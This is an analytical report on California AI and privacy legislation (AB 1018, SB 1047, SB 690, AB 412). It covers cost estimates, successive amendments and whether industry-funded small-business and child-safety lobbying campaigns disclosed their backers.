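SHRM's main complaint was that employers could not tell which tools the bill covered. It asked about a basic applicant tracking system that sorts résumés by keyword, a platform that adds up performance data, and an AI tool that drafts job descriptions. Under the bill's definitions, the drafting tool would not have been covered, because it gives no score or recommendation about anyone. The résumé sorter probably was covered in March 2025, and SHRM had reason to object that the bill treated an ordinary tool much like an advanced one.

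CalChamber asked about odder examples in its June and August letters: a calendar program that shows whether a business can offer someone an appointment, software that tells a company whether it needs more staff, and a system that routes callers to the right department of a medical center. The summer text could arguably have covered these, because it applied to any system that "facilitated" a decision with a material effect on access to a job or service. The amendments of September 5, 2025 mostly settled the question by limiting the bill to systems that took in a person's personal information and used it to evaluate that person or predict something about them, which a calendar program doesn't do.

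Even after the amendments, the bill plausibly still covered one of CalChamber's examples, a factory that uses cameras to recognize a worker without a helmet and keep the worker out of a dangerous area. Such a system classifies a person and affects the assignment of work. The factory could have met the advance notice rule with a general notice on its website, but the bill would also have required a written explanation within five days each time the system kept a worker out.

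SHRM supported its warning with a January 2024 survey of more than 2,300 human resources professionals. About a quarter of their organizations used AI for human resources work, and nearly two thirds of those had started within the past year. Among those that used it for hiring, 88 percent said it saved time or made them more efficient, 35 percent said it cut costs and 20 percent said it helped reduce possible bias. These answers show what employers think they would lose by giving up the tools, but not whether a law like AB 1018 would make them do so. The bill never took effect, so that prediction wasn't tested.

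### The cost estimates

In September 2025, opponents sent senators a *Floor Alert* under the Cost Driver label, saying AB 1018 would cost the state nearly $80 million across four bodies alone, plus hundreds of millions elsewhere, and would cost businesses "billions". The alert gave no source or calculation for the business figure.

The Senate Appropriations Committee collected the figures for government from the agencies, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted them in its September analysis.

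| Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| UC Health, the University of California's hospitals and clinics | $42 million once, then about $24 million a year |
| State Controller's Office | About $1.4 million in each of two years, then $761,000 a year, if it used such systems |
| Department of Justice | $2.5 million or less |
| Civil Rights Department | About $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million a year |
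| Health and Human Services Agency | From the low millions to the low tens of millions a year |
| State Water Board | Millions a year |
| Committee staff, for local agencies | Possibly hundreds of millions a year |
| Judicial Council, for the courts | $200 million to $300 million a year |

The "nearly $80 million" figure comes from the first four rows, which add up to about $76 million only if one combines one-time and yearly costs and counts more than one year for some agencies. The ongoing yearly cost would be closer to $29 million. UC Health, a single hospital system, accounts for $66 million of the estimated total.

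The largest estimate came from the Judicial Council of California, at about $200 million to $300 million a year, or $3.4 million to $5.2 million for each of the state's 58 trial courts. In its floor alerts, the council named three kinds of tool (pretrial risk scores, tests for sex offenders, and a website that helps low-income drivers reduce traffic fines) but did not explain how it reached the total. It also estimated that if the legislature gave it no money and the courts had to stop using the tools, the extra work would cost from $120 million to over $200 million a year. By the council's own figures, abandoning the tools would probably cost less than complying, so the bill could have cost the courts less than $300 million. Losing the tools would have had other drawbacks, including longer waits in jail.

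In May 2025, however, the California Department of Technology reported that no state agency used high-risk automated systems, according to CalMatters, which noted historical evidence to the contrary. Bauer-Kahan said the cost estimates surprised her because CalMatters had found that such systems were not widespread in state government.

The two documents don't directly contradict each other. The department's inventory covered state agencies, so it probably left out the courts, the university's hospitals and the counties, which gave the largest estimates. The inventory also used the term "high-risk", which agencies could read narrowly. In the Senate's analysis, the state prison department says it uses no platforms it considers automated decision systems, then lists several risk assessment tools, including COMPAS. Agencies could also define these systems broadly when estimating costs. The Water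 Board did something like this when it counted Excel workbooks, which the September 5 text excluded by name.

### How the bill shrank

LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists seven amended versions of AB 1018. The last four made the largest concessions to business.

The July 17, 2025 amendments dropped the right to opt out and the deployers' outside audits, and delayed developers' audits to January 1, 2030. Developers would have to re-evaluate a system once a year instead of after every substantial modification. The bill also let firms send the advance notice by automatic reply. CalChamber complained that this changed how the notice was delivered but not its contents, although the bill's author had agreed in committee to a general notice.

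The September 5 amendments addressed that complaint by allowing a general notice on a website. They also exempted generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, unless someone intended or advertised the system for consequential decisions. This exempted ordinary chatbots, probably the AI tools many small firms used most, but a chatbot sold for ranking tenants would still have been covered. Other changes cut the record-keeping period from ten years to five, directed courts to consider a defendant's assets when setting a penalty, and excused employers from explaining the results when software sorted résumés by genuine job requirements.

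A week later Bauer-Kahan paused the bill. On September 13 the Senate moved it to the inactive file at Scott Wiener's request, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Wiener had voted for AB 1018 in the Senate Judiciary Committee, so the request was probably routine.

The August 21, 2026 version greatly narrowed the bill. It removed the developers' evaluations (by then called impact assessments), the outside audits, and the Attorney General's right to demand the results. Firms would have had to explain a decision and offer a correction or an appeal only after an "adverse outcome", such as a rejection or materially worse terms. The bill no longer covered criminal justice, utilities, elections, legal services or public accommodations, and it exempted health care providers from most of its requirements. These changes removed most of the basis for the two best-known cost estimates, from the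 courts and UC Health.

In 2025, CalChamber had been willing to accept assessments if the notices and appeals were removed, but a year later Bauer-Kahan kept the notices and appeals and removed the assessments. That change also took out the part of the bill with the best evidence behind it, the testing that could catch a bias like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found.

On August 28, three days before the session ended, the final amendments made three more concessions to business. Only the Attorney General could sue. Until 2030, firms would generally get 60 days to fix a violation before a suit. The rights to a correction and an appeal would apply only to deployers with more than 25 employees, which brought back a size exemption about as large as the one in AB 331.

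### A property manager with 12 employees

A hypothetical company with 12 employees manages apartment buildings and buys tenant-screening scores from a vendor. Each year it gets 400 applications, signs 100 leases and rejects 300 applicants. The table shows what the company and its vendor would have owed under two versions of the bill.

| | July 17, 2025 | August 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager:** before the decision | Tell applicants which software and version it uses, what the software measures, which factors weigh most and whether a person will review the result | Tell applicants that it uses such software and how to learn more |
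| **Manager:** after the decision | Explain the decision to all 400 applicants within five days | Explain it to the 300 rejected applicants within 30 days, with details on request |
| **Manager:** correction and appeal | Offer both to every applicant | None, because it has 25 or fewer employees |
| **Manager:** staff and records | Name an employee to oversee compliance; keep records for ten years after it stops using the score | Keep records for five years after it stops |
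| **Vendor:** testing | Evaluate accuracy and unequal effects every year; hire an auditor from 2030 | None |
| **Vendor:** information for the manager | Test results, instructions and technical details | Instructions and technical details |
| **Enforcement** | Attorney General, Civil Rights Department and some local prosecutors | Attorney General only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

If the company used only an ordinary consumer credit score, it would have had no obligations under either version. Federal credit reporting law already requires a landlord to notify an applicant it rejects because of a screening company's report, and both versions let a firm avoid sending a duplicate notice.

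The 2025 text would have placed a real but manageable burden on this company. Software could send the notices. If one in ten rejected applicants appealed and each appeal took two hours, handling them would take 60 hours a year, or about a week and a half of one person's time. The company would also have depended on the vendor for most of the information it had to give applicants.

The penalties were the more serious worry. Both versions allowed up to $25,000 per violation, and neither made clear whether a firm that forgot 300 notices had committed one violation or 300. If each notice counted separately, the maximum was $7.5 million. A court would be unlikely to impose that on a firm with 12 employees, but this might do little to reassure the owner or the owner's insurer. By August 2026, the 60-day period to fix a violation had removed most of that risk for a firm that made an honest mistake.

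It is less clear how much the 2026 version would have helped the rejected applicants. They would have learned that software had scored them and could have asked which factors counted against them. But they could not have made the company correct an error in the score, and nobody would have had to check whether the score treated Black applicants worse than white applicants with the same history. Bauer-Kahan had almost completely met the small business objection as it applied to this company, but had removed most of the tenants' protections in doing so.

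### Opposition after the narrowing

Opponents remained after the latest amendments. On August 24, 2026, the Orange County Business Council called the changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill because it would add a state compliance and liability system to the existing rules. The council said that uncertainty and possible civil liability could discourage small and midsize firms in particular. But its objection to adding new rules would apply to any bill on the subject, even one that covered few small firms.

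In its *Floor Alert* (2026), CalChamber conceded that the amendments reduced some costs, and it no longer gave a dollar figure. Its first objection, repeated from June 2025, was that the bill should cover only tools that replace human decisions, not those that assist them. Labor and civil rights groups had objected to a similar limit in AB 2930.

CalChamber also complained that the bill did not leave enforcement to the Attorney General alone, allow 60 days to fix violations, or apply only to larger businesses. Those complaints were accurate for the text before August 28. The final amendments largely met the first two demands and partly met the third, setting a threshold of 25 employees where CalChamber had asked for 100. CalChamber had also wanted the bill to stop local governments from writing their own rules, but the amendments did not do this, and they kept the notices.

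That was not enough to bring AB 1018 to a vote. The California Hospital Association still lists its position as opposed through a coalition, although its members had exemptions by then. FastDemocracy shows no Senate floor vote on the bill in 2026, and reviving it will require a new bill in the 2027–2028 session.

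## Were the small business and public interest campaigns what they claimed to be?

Most of the campaigns were partly what they claimed to be. Real founders and shop owners signed the letters, and many had something to lose. But a company, investor or trade group had usually recruited them and often written the words they signed. In two campaigns, the organizer also hid its name from people who needed to know it. Google emailed small firms a petition against a browser privacy bill, and the petition carried only another group's name. OpenAI paid for a child safety coalition whose invitations did not mention OpenAI.

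### Who paid, who wrote it and who knew

A legislator who receives a letter from 20 shop owners would want to know who paid for it, who wrote it, whether the owners understood it and whether the organizer identified itself. Whether the organizer identified itself separates grassroots lobbying from astroturfing, and it matters because a legislator can't take into account an interest she doesn't know about.

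These facts don't show whether an argument is right, because company-funded campaigns and volunteers can both make true or false claims. Form letters don't prove much either, because groups of every kind write letters for their supporters to send.

### Y Combinator's founders

Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called its June 2024 letter against SB 1047 a "grassroots letter" that "bubbled up from our community of founders" in less than 48 hours, according to Politico. Transformer reported that Y Combinator organized the letter. Both accounts can be true, since founders can willingly sign a letter that someone else organized, but Lowe's description leaves out the organizer's role.

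Y Combinator was open about its role. Lowe spoke for it in public, and legislators knew the letter came from Y Combinator. It is less clear what the signers knew about the bill. They had two days to sign, in the same week that an Assembly committee rewrote parts of the bill, and the letter contained the false claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Founders who have sold shares to Y Combinator and rely on its contacts also have a reason to sign when it asks.

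Y Combinator organized the letter under its own name as the voice of "Little Tech", and real startups signed it. But Y Combinator had larger interests of its own. The American Prospect pointed out in August 2024 that it and Andreessen Horowitz both held stakes in OpenAI, which also opposed the bill. Y Combinator was lobbying formally in California for the first time, through a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom.

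### The Chamber's poll

Just before the final votes on SB 1047, CalChamber promoted a poll in which 46 percent of likely voters opposed the bill, 28 percent supported it and 26 percent were neutral. The firm Bold Decision had surveyed more than 1,000 Californians between August 9 and 12. The Chamber gave the result to Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full question, which The American Prospect then obtained.

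Respondents read that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and that "small startup companies" might face fines in the tens of millions of dollars for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that, according to some, such rules would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. The pollster then asked whether, given this, they supported the proposal. The question did not mention catastrophic harm, safety plans or the $100 million threshold.

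Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, said the question came directly from the bill's language and pointed to the passages on penalties. The poll's penalty figures were about right for a company with a model just over the threshold. But hardly any small startup could have had such a model, and the Attorney General would have had to win the penalty in court. When the pollster asked the question, the bill still created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, though it had no power to approve or reject a model. Legislators had removed the office by the time the Chamber promoted the result, so the poll described a provision that was no longer in the bill.

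Supporters of regulation had polls of their own.

| When, in 2024 | Who commissioned the poll | Support for SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill | 77% |
| July | AI Policy Institute, a polling group that favors regulation | 59% |
| Early August | AI Policy Institute | 65% |
| August 9–12 | CalChamber | 28% |
| Late August | AI Policy Institute | 70% |

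Differences in wording can explain the 42-point gap between two polls taken in the same month, which is too large to be due to chance, since a poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about three points either way. The AI Policy Institute told people that the bill would require safety tests and would make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". That is much closer to the bill, but it mentions no costs or objections, and few people are against appropriate precautions. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill called the Chamber's question "really badly biased" and the institute's "a much fairer question".

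Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so each poll mainly measured how people reacted to its description of the bill. The Chamber's description was the more misleading of the two, but the Chamber put its name on the poll, so the poll was not astroturfing.

### Andreessen Horowitz and its allies

Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned openly. It wrote to Wiener on its own letterhead and, according to Transformer, launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, reported that the firm had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, to press for a veto.

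The complaint against Andreessen Horowitz concerns accuracy. *Lies and deception*, an article Lovely wrote with Transformer, collected the firm's false statements. For example, the firm said that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The bill's text at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The firm did not respond to Lovely's request for comment. The article is too sweeping in places. It treats the firm's warning about a kill switch as plainly false, although the June wording was loose enough to give it some basis, and it calls statements lies without showing that the firm knew they were untrue.

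Fei-Fei Li's *Fortune* article against the bill did not disclose that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI company. Li may well have held the same view without the investment, but readers would have taken her for a disinterested academic. Lovely also noted that Nancy Pelosi cited Li and the eight House Democrats who had asked for a veto, and that OpenAI's letter then cited Pelosi and the House Democrats. A governor who counted these as separate opinions would have overestimated how many people had examined the bill.

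The American Prospect calculated that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, the three Silicon Valley representatives whose names led the House letter, had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software firms whose trade groups opposed the bill. That was nearly half of what their top 20 contributors had given. The total includes donations from the companies' employees and goes back decades before SB 1047, so it is better evidence of a long relationship with the industry than of payment for one letter. The magazine corrected its article, which had first said that an Andreessen Horowitz partner got early access to the Chamber's poll.

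### Wealthy donors on the other side

Critics of SB 1047 made a similar charge, with some factual basis, that its sponsors depended on a few rich people who worry about AI. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has reported giving millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have covered. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, helped craft the bill and also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, on safety. Musk endorsed SB 1047 days after he and Hendrycks spoke about it.

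The sponsors were fairly transparent. The Center was a named co-sponsor of the bill, and its main funder published its grants. Nobody has shown that the bill's other supporters, who included unions and small AI companies, misunderstood what they were backing. It is still reasonable to charge that a few donors helped decide which AI risks reached the legislature, since they could do that without hiding anything. A financial motive is harder to see, because the bill would have cost Anthropic and xAI money, though it might have cost their rivals more.

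OpenAI has raised the same question about nonprofits that criticize it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's side wants to know who funds them and whether those backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. One of OpenAI's clues was that the chair of a group critical of it lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The couple behind that company told the San Francisco Standard that the street used to be called Tesla Street and Musk knew nothing about it.

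### The Connected Commerce Council's members

The Connected Commerce Council (3C), which speaks for small businesses, takes money from large ones. It registered in Washington in May 2018, and its website advertised the "support and expertise" of Facebook, Google, Amazon and the payments company Square, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Jake Ward, then its president, said in a Washington Post article that the Daily Herald reprinted, "We are not, and will not work for, Big Tech." In the same article, Google said it supported groups like 3C.

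In early 2022, as 3C lobbied against antitrust bills in Congress, its public directory listed about 5,000 member businesses. Politico contacted 70 of them for *Group backed by tech giants claims thousands of members* (2022), and 61 said they were not members. Many had never heard of the group. Katherine Watier Ong, who runs a digital marketing company in Virginia, had signed up for what looked like a webinar. She wanted legislators to rein in Google and Facebook.

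Rob Retzlaff, 3C's executive director, responded that every listed business had signed up for an event, an email list or a free tool, and had thereby accepted terms that mentioned a membership directory. "3C membership is free and the barrier is very low," he said. 3C took the directory down after Politico's calls began, which Retzlaff said was to update it. 3C then put its membership at about 16,000.

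Retzlaff's answer may be accurate about the paperwork, but if a person can join by asking for free software, the number of members doesn't show how many agree with 3C on antitrust law. Politico did not explain how it chose the 70 businesses, so its 87 percent figure can't be applied to the whole directory. Even a much lower figure would make the directory useless as evidence of support.

Some members knew about 3C's ties to large tech companies. Frankie DiCarlantonio, a restaurant owner in Ohio, understood that 3C was an "outlet" for Amazon and Google. Alan Meyer, who sells kettle corn in Illinois, had doubts about Google and was sorry that it funded the group, but said that the money for advocacy wasn't going to come from small businesses. This is the best defense of 3C, and Retzlaff made it too when he asked whether anyone in Congress would consult small firms about antitrust law without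 groups like his. But there were other groups, such as the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which was organizing small businesses in favor of regulating Amazon.

### Google's emails about a browser bill

AB 566, a 2025 privacy bill by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, required web browsers to offer a setting that tells every website not to share the user's personal information. Google, which makes the most used browser and earns most of its money from advertising, took no public position on the bill.

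In April 2025 Google emailed small business owners, warning that the bill would "hurt your ability to use online ads to reach customers" and asking them to sign a petition. The petition carried 3C's name, not Google's, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025). Navah Hopkins, a recipient who lived in Rhode Island, called the message misleading because it suggested that the bill would take away Google's advertising tools.

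Google had similarly emailed people who had taken its Grow with Google training program in 2024, when it was fighting an earlier version of the bill, which Newsom vetoed. Bianca Blomquist, the California director of Small Business Majority, a nonprofit that represents 85,000 small firms, got the email and saw it as proof that Google was using data from its partners for advocacy. She said that owners often sign on for or against bills "without having an understanding of what it does".

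The people who got these emails knew that Google had sent them, but legislators did not know about the campaign. Lowenthal learned of it only when a reporter asked him. He also said that his office had received no signatures or messages from small business owners, so the petition may have reached few of the people it was meant to influence.

Google did not respond to The Markup's questions. A 3C spokesperson declined to answer a list of questions but said that owners were "deeply concerned" about the bill's effect on their advertising. Google's filings show no payment to 3C for lobbying in California. They show nearly $100,000 to CalChamber, which led the public opposition to AB 566, and $2,500 to TechNet, which also opposed it. CalChamber would not say what Google's payment was for. It could have been for other bills, since Google had registered to lobby on 17 of them that year, though Google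 took a public position on only one.

The Connected Commerce Council (3C) then asked Newsom to veto AB 566. Its *AB 566 Veto Request to Governor Newsom* (2025) cited the group's own finding that more than 2.5 million small businesses in California sell online. That is how many firms the bill might have affected, and it doesn't show how many objected. Newsom signed the bill.

This campaign comes closest to astroturfing of all the small business campaigns. Google paid 3C and gathered signatures for its petition, and the legislators it addressed could not see Google's part in it. But the concern was real, because targeted ads work less well if more people opt out, and some small firms depend on them.

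### Who was behind the AB 1018 letters

3C published the June and August 2025 letters against AB 1018, but their text does not mention 3C or its funders. It describes the signers only as "the undersigned California small business owners".

The subject line suggests that one organizer wrote the letters from a template. It reads "AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems", followed by the words "Preference Signal". AB 1018 had nothing to do with preference signals, the term for the browser opt-out in AB 566, the other bill that 3C was fighting. The words appear in both the June and August letters, so neither the 21 signers nor 3C had corrected them in two months. Wall and colleagues also left their argument unchanged, despite Bauer-Kahan's concessions in July.

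The owners may have agreed with the letters they signed, even though someone else wrote them and the subject line was careless. No reporter seems to have asked them, and none of the owners has publicly disowned the letters. One signer's firm, EcomBack, is also listed as a supporter of another small business bill in 2026, which suggests that its owner follows such bills.

3C's publicity used larger numbers. Connected Commerce Council's *Small Business Owners Fight Back Against Heavy-Handed Digital Mandates* (2025), a July press release, said that more than 500 owners were speaking out against AB 566 and AB 1018. It named two who had met with legislators that week, Todd Bailey of GreyDot Media and Jerick Sobie of Lucky Feet Shoes. Neither man signed the AB 1018 letters. Sobie did make his own argument about the bill, that the state was investing in AI for itself while holding small firms to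 a more expensive standard. He spoke again at an August event that 3C organized with Michelle Mak, who sells baby products, according to Connected Commerce Council's *California Small Business Owners Sound Alarm on Harmful Tech Policy Proposals* (2025). 3C did not list the 500, who may have been people who signed a petition.

The Connected Commerce Council (3C) also recruits selectively. On its page *Your voice matters. Join our network*, it says that it works with Amazon sellers "who understand how the current eCommerce landscape benefits their business". Owners who find Amazon's terms unfair are unlikely to sign up. The letters are therefore good evidence that some small firms opposed AB 1018, but not of what most small firms thought.

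### Real lawsuits and SB 690

SB 690, a 2026 bill by state senator Anna Caballero, was about website tracking rather than AI, but many of the same groups fought over it. The small business complaint was real and well documented.

A pen register is a device that records the numbers a phone dials without recording the conversation. In 2015 legislators amended the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law, to bar anyone from using one without consent or a court order. Lawyers later argued that ordinary website software does the same thing when it logs a visitor's IP address, the number that routes data to a device. Plaintiffs can recover $5,000 per violation without proving harm. *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that Gytahnna Loffgren, whose family runs a small solar panel company, found in May that she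 faced a suit for over $35,000.

The bill's sponsor, the Alliance for Legal Fairness, said that the number of lawsuits had grown from about 600 to 4,000 in 18 months. In one example, a single lawyer had acted as plaintiff against about 40 plumbing and air conditioning companies around Sacramento. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, also described a problem. Their analysis, *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), called the pen register law "a poster child for abusive lawsuits".

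Andrew Kingman, a lawyer and lobbyist, created the Alliance in 2024. He is also general counsel of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group whose backers include Amazon, Meta, Google and Mastercard. The Alliance spent over $234,000 on SB 690 in two quarters of 2026. It recruited its witnesses by searching court records for small firms that lawyers had sued.

The committee's analysis lists more than 270 supporters, including six Ace Hardware stores, at least ten plumbing, roofing, heating and solar companies, and a brewery. It lists the trade groups of Meta, Google and Amazon but not the companies themselves, although CalMatters reported that all three backed the bill and that Meta was one of the most involved. Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports said that large technology companies use smaller organizations "as the mouthpiece" because their own brands may be too toxic.

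Kingman declined to comment on the record about whether his coalition was a proxy for large technology companies. Caballero's spokesperson said the goal had always been to stop frivolous lawsuits.

The bill's first version gave the most support to the charge that the campaign was cover for large companies. It would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the wiretapping and recording laws as well as the pen register law, which was far more than a small business with an ordinary website needed. Committee staff called the exemption "too blunt". It would also have covered the kind of claim that Meta lost before a San Francisco jury, which found that the company had collected intimate health data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app, without their consent. Meta has appealed, and CalMatters reported that damages could reach $8 billion.

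Caballero then narrowed the bill to pen register claims on websites and apps, which only the Attorney General can now bring. Ultraviolet, a women's advocacy group, and the Tech Oversight Project dropped their opposition. The bill passed on August 28, according to Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* (2026). Newsom's signature ended pending claims filed since January 1, 2025, according to *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026).

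The final law also protects Meta and Google from these claims. Legislators could have limited it to small firms, but the Alliance wrote that if lawyers can still sue the companies that supply analytics, payroll or shipping software, those companies will charge their small customers more. This is the same price argument as in the AB 1018 fight, and it is plausible here for the same reason.

The Alliance's case for leaving enforcement to the state was weaker. The Alliance said in its own letter the Attorney General had never enforced the 1967 law against online activity. Committee staff thought consumers would lose little, because they can still sue over serious snooping under other statutes. Pan and colleagues reported that plaintiffs' lawyers were already doing so.

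The opponents also had a stake in the outcome. The roughly 70 groups that opposed the first version included the ACLU's California lobbying arm, unions and privacy groups, but also Consumer Attorneys of California, the trade association of lawyers who bring suits like these.

The owners who testified for SB 690 knew what they were supporting, since most had been sued and the analysis named the Alliance as the bill's sponsor. The record does not show how much each large company paid. Calling the whole campaign astroturf is unfair to people like Loffgren, though the term fits how the first draft used their complaint.

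### The American Innovators Network

In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator set up a coalition called the American Innovators Network. It describes its members as startups that, "unlike Big Tech", have no lawyers or lobbyists ready to react to new rules. On the coalition's page *Protecting California's Little Tech Innovators*, the appeal to join ends with "Paid for by American Innovators Network", and the page's text does not name the two investors.

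The network targeted AB 1064, a bill by Bauer-Kahan that would have kept companies from offering AI companions to children unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of harm such as encouraging self-injury. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) found that the network had spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 digital ads about California politics. Over two dozen of them attacked AB 1064, saying it would "hurt classrooms" and block tools that students and teachers need. Others asked legislators to "stand with Little Tech".

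The classroom ads rested on a contested reading of the bill. Industry groups said its definition of an AI companion was broad enough to include educational tools. If so, the ads' warning was fair. But a parent who saw the ad on Facebook would not have learned from it that the bill was about companion chatbots and self-harm, or that venture capital investors were behind the ad. In letters to Newsom, the network argued that smaller companies would find speculative lawsuits hard to absorb, an argument closer to the network's stated purpose.

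The network was a small part of the effort. It reported $40,000 in California lobbying in the first half of 2025, compared with nearly $200,000 each for TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which Google, Apple and Amazon help to fund. On the other side, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California reported $1,500. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder, gives money to Tech Oversight's parent organization and to Tech Policy Press, which published Lima-Strong's article and disclosed this in the text.

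Reporters easily linked the network to its founders, so it was not a secret front. But its "paid for by" line was little help to the public, who had never heard the name it listed.

### OpenAI's child safety coalition

The clearest case of hidden funding in 2026 involved a group that supported regulation. It began publicly on January 9, when Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI announced that they would jointly back a ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before, which Newsom vetoed. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million.

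Other children's advocates objected, and EPIC (2026) joined a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it was too narrow and limited families' ability to sue. Common Sense Media met with opposing groups in February, and the two partners put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition grew out of that change of plan, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

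In March the coalition asked child safety groups to endorse its policy priorities. Neither the messages nor the coalition's website mentioned OpenAI, which funded the coalition entirely, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation relayed in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* (2026). One nonprofit leader called learning of the funding "a very grimy feeling" and the emails "pretty misleading". At least two organizations withdrew. Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, reported that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the group. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, had found out about OpenAI's role and declined to join.

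OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment. It could fairly say that it had announced its support for the ballot measure two months earlier, and that local television had reported its part in the coalition. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarizes that NBC Bay Area story, which presented OpenAI as joining the coalition. But joining a coalition is different from being its only funder, and a nonprofit that gets an email from a parents' group shouldn't have to search the news to find out who funds the group.

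The Standard described the priorities as vague but fairly uncontroversial, so the endorsers may have agreed with all of them. They objected because their names would make a company's proposal look like a parents' movement. By August OpenAI was supporting a children's chatbot bill under its own name, in a letter to Newsom titled *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

### A small developer argument with no company behind it

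Some groups argue for small developers without a large company's help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit funded largely by its members' donations, opposed AB 412, a 2025 bill by Bauer-Kahan. The bill would have made developers keep lists of the registered copyrighted works in their training data and help rights holders identify them, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day per violation.

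EFF made the same case against AB 412 that Andreessen Horowitz had made against SB 1047. It said a two-person startup building an open-source chatbot would have the same duties as Google or Meta, and that the bill would build a "regulatory moat" around the largest companies. The argument fits AB 412 much better, because that bill had no threshold like SB 1047's $100 million. A single violation lasting a year could have cost the two founders $365,000. The bill exempted noncommercial work only at academic and government institutions, so a hobbyist working alone could have faced the same penalty.

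EFF wrote under its own name and asked its readers to contact their legislators, which is grassroots lobbying. Its other positions make it hard to see as a proxy for industry. EFF fought the first version of SB 690, which Meta and Google backed, calling it the "Corporate Cover-Up Act" and asking Californians to call their legislators to oppose it.

EFF's position on AB 412 suited large AI companies in one way, because they also face copyright claims over their training data and would have had to keep the same lists. That does not mean the argument came from a company like Google, and legislators who dismissed every small developer argument as a front would have missed a genuine one.

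### When recruiting customers works

Edward Walker, a sociologist at UCLA who studies how companies mobilize the public, told The Markup companies usually turn to their users when they feel threatened and no longer think ordinary lobbying will be enough. This works only if the users already care, as when video game players fought limits on violent games and students at for-profit colleges fought an Obama administration plan to cut off their federal aid. Walker said these campaigns can backfire, and are more likely to if the company recruits people in a scattershot way.

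Jeremy Mack, director of the Phoenix Project, which tracks front organizations in the Bay Area, was less sure about the risk. "Frankly, it mostly works," he said. He thought companies use the method sparingly because the public would otherwise notice how much control they have over people's information.

The California campaigns fit Walker's account well. Kingman's coalition picked owners out of court records, so nearly all of them already had a grievance, and they made persuasive witnesses. Google's message to a mailing list reached a woman in Rhode Island who thought it was misleading and the director of a small business group who didn't believe it, and both told reporters. OpenAI's coalition approached professional advocates, who were more likely than most people to ask who was paying, and at least two left when they found out.

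## Which arguments moved legislators?

Arguments about startups and small firms changed the text of SB 1047 and AB 1018 more than they changed votes. Both bills passed every recorded vote. Some Democrats voted against SB 1047 and others declined to vote on AB 1018, but they may have had reasons unrelated to small business. The changes to the text are easier to trace to these arguments, because several match what opponents had asked for. The discrimination argument had nearly the opposite result. Every Assembly Democrat who voted on AB 1018 voted for it, but the bill later lost its rules on testing for bias.

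### How to tell what persuaded a legislator

Legislators seldom explain their votes, and when they do, they may give the reason that sounds best. Observers therefore have to infer which arguments moved them from amendments, staff analyses, hearing remarks and votes.

An amendment that closely follows a request is good evidence of what moved legislators. In 2024 Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal wrote a bill to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harms to children. It won unanimous votes until it reached the Senate Appropriations Committee, which lowered the fines and made the law harder to trigger. The changes closely followed Meta's recommendations, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Lowenthal shelved the bill and said the tech lobby was "confident in its relationships at very specific pain points in the policy-making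 process".

Most amendments are harder to attribute to a single argument. In August 2024 legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, and either of two reasons would have been enough. Startup investors had attacked the division as an unchecked regulator. The state, which had a structural budget deficit in the tens of billions of dollars, had also estimated that the division and its board would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

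Staff replies to an argument are more informative than its mere appearance in a staff analysis, because the analyses print letters from both sides whether or not anyone believed them. In April 2025 the Assembly privacy committee's staff answered CalChamber's demand to exempt firms with 100 or fewer employees from AB 1018 by writing that small startups "with a handful of employees may create widely-used ADS" (automated decision systems), and that the bill already took account of how many people a system affected.

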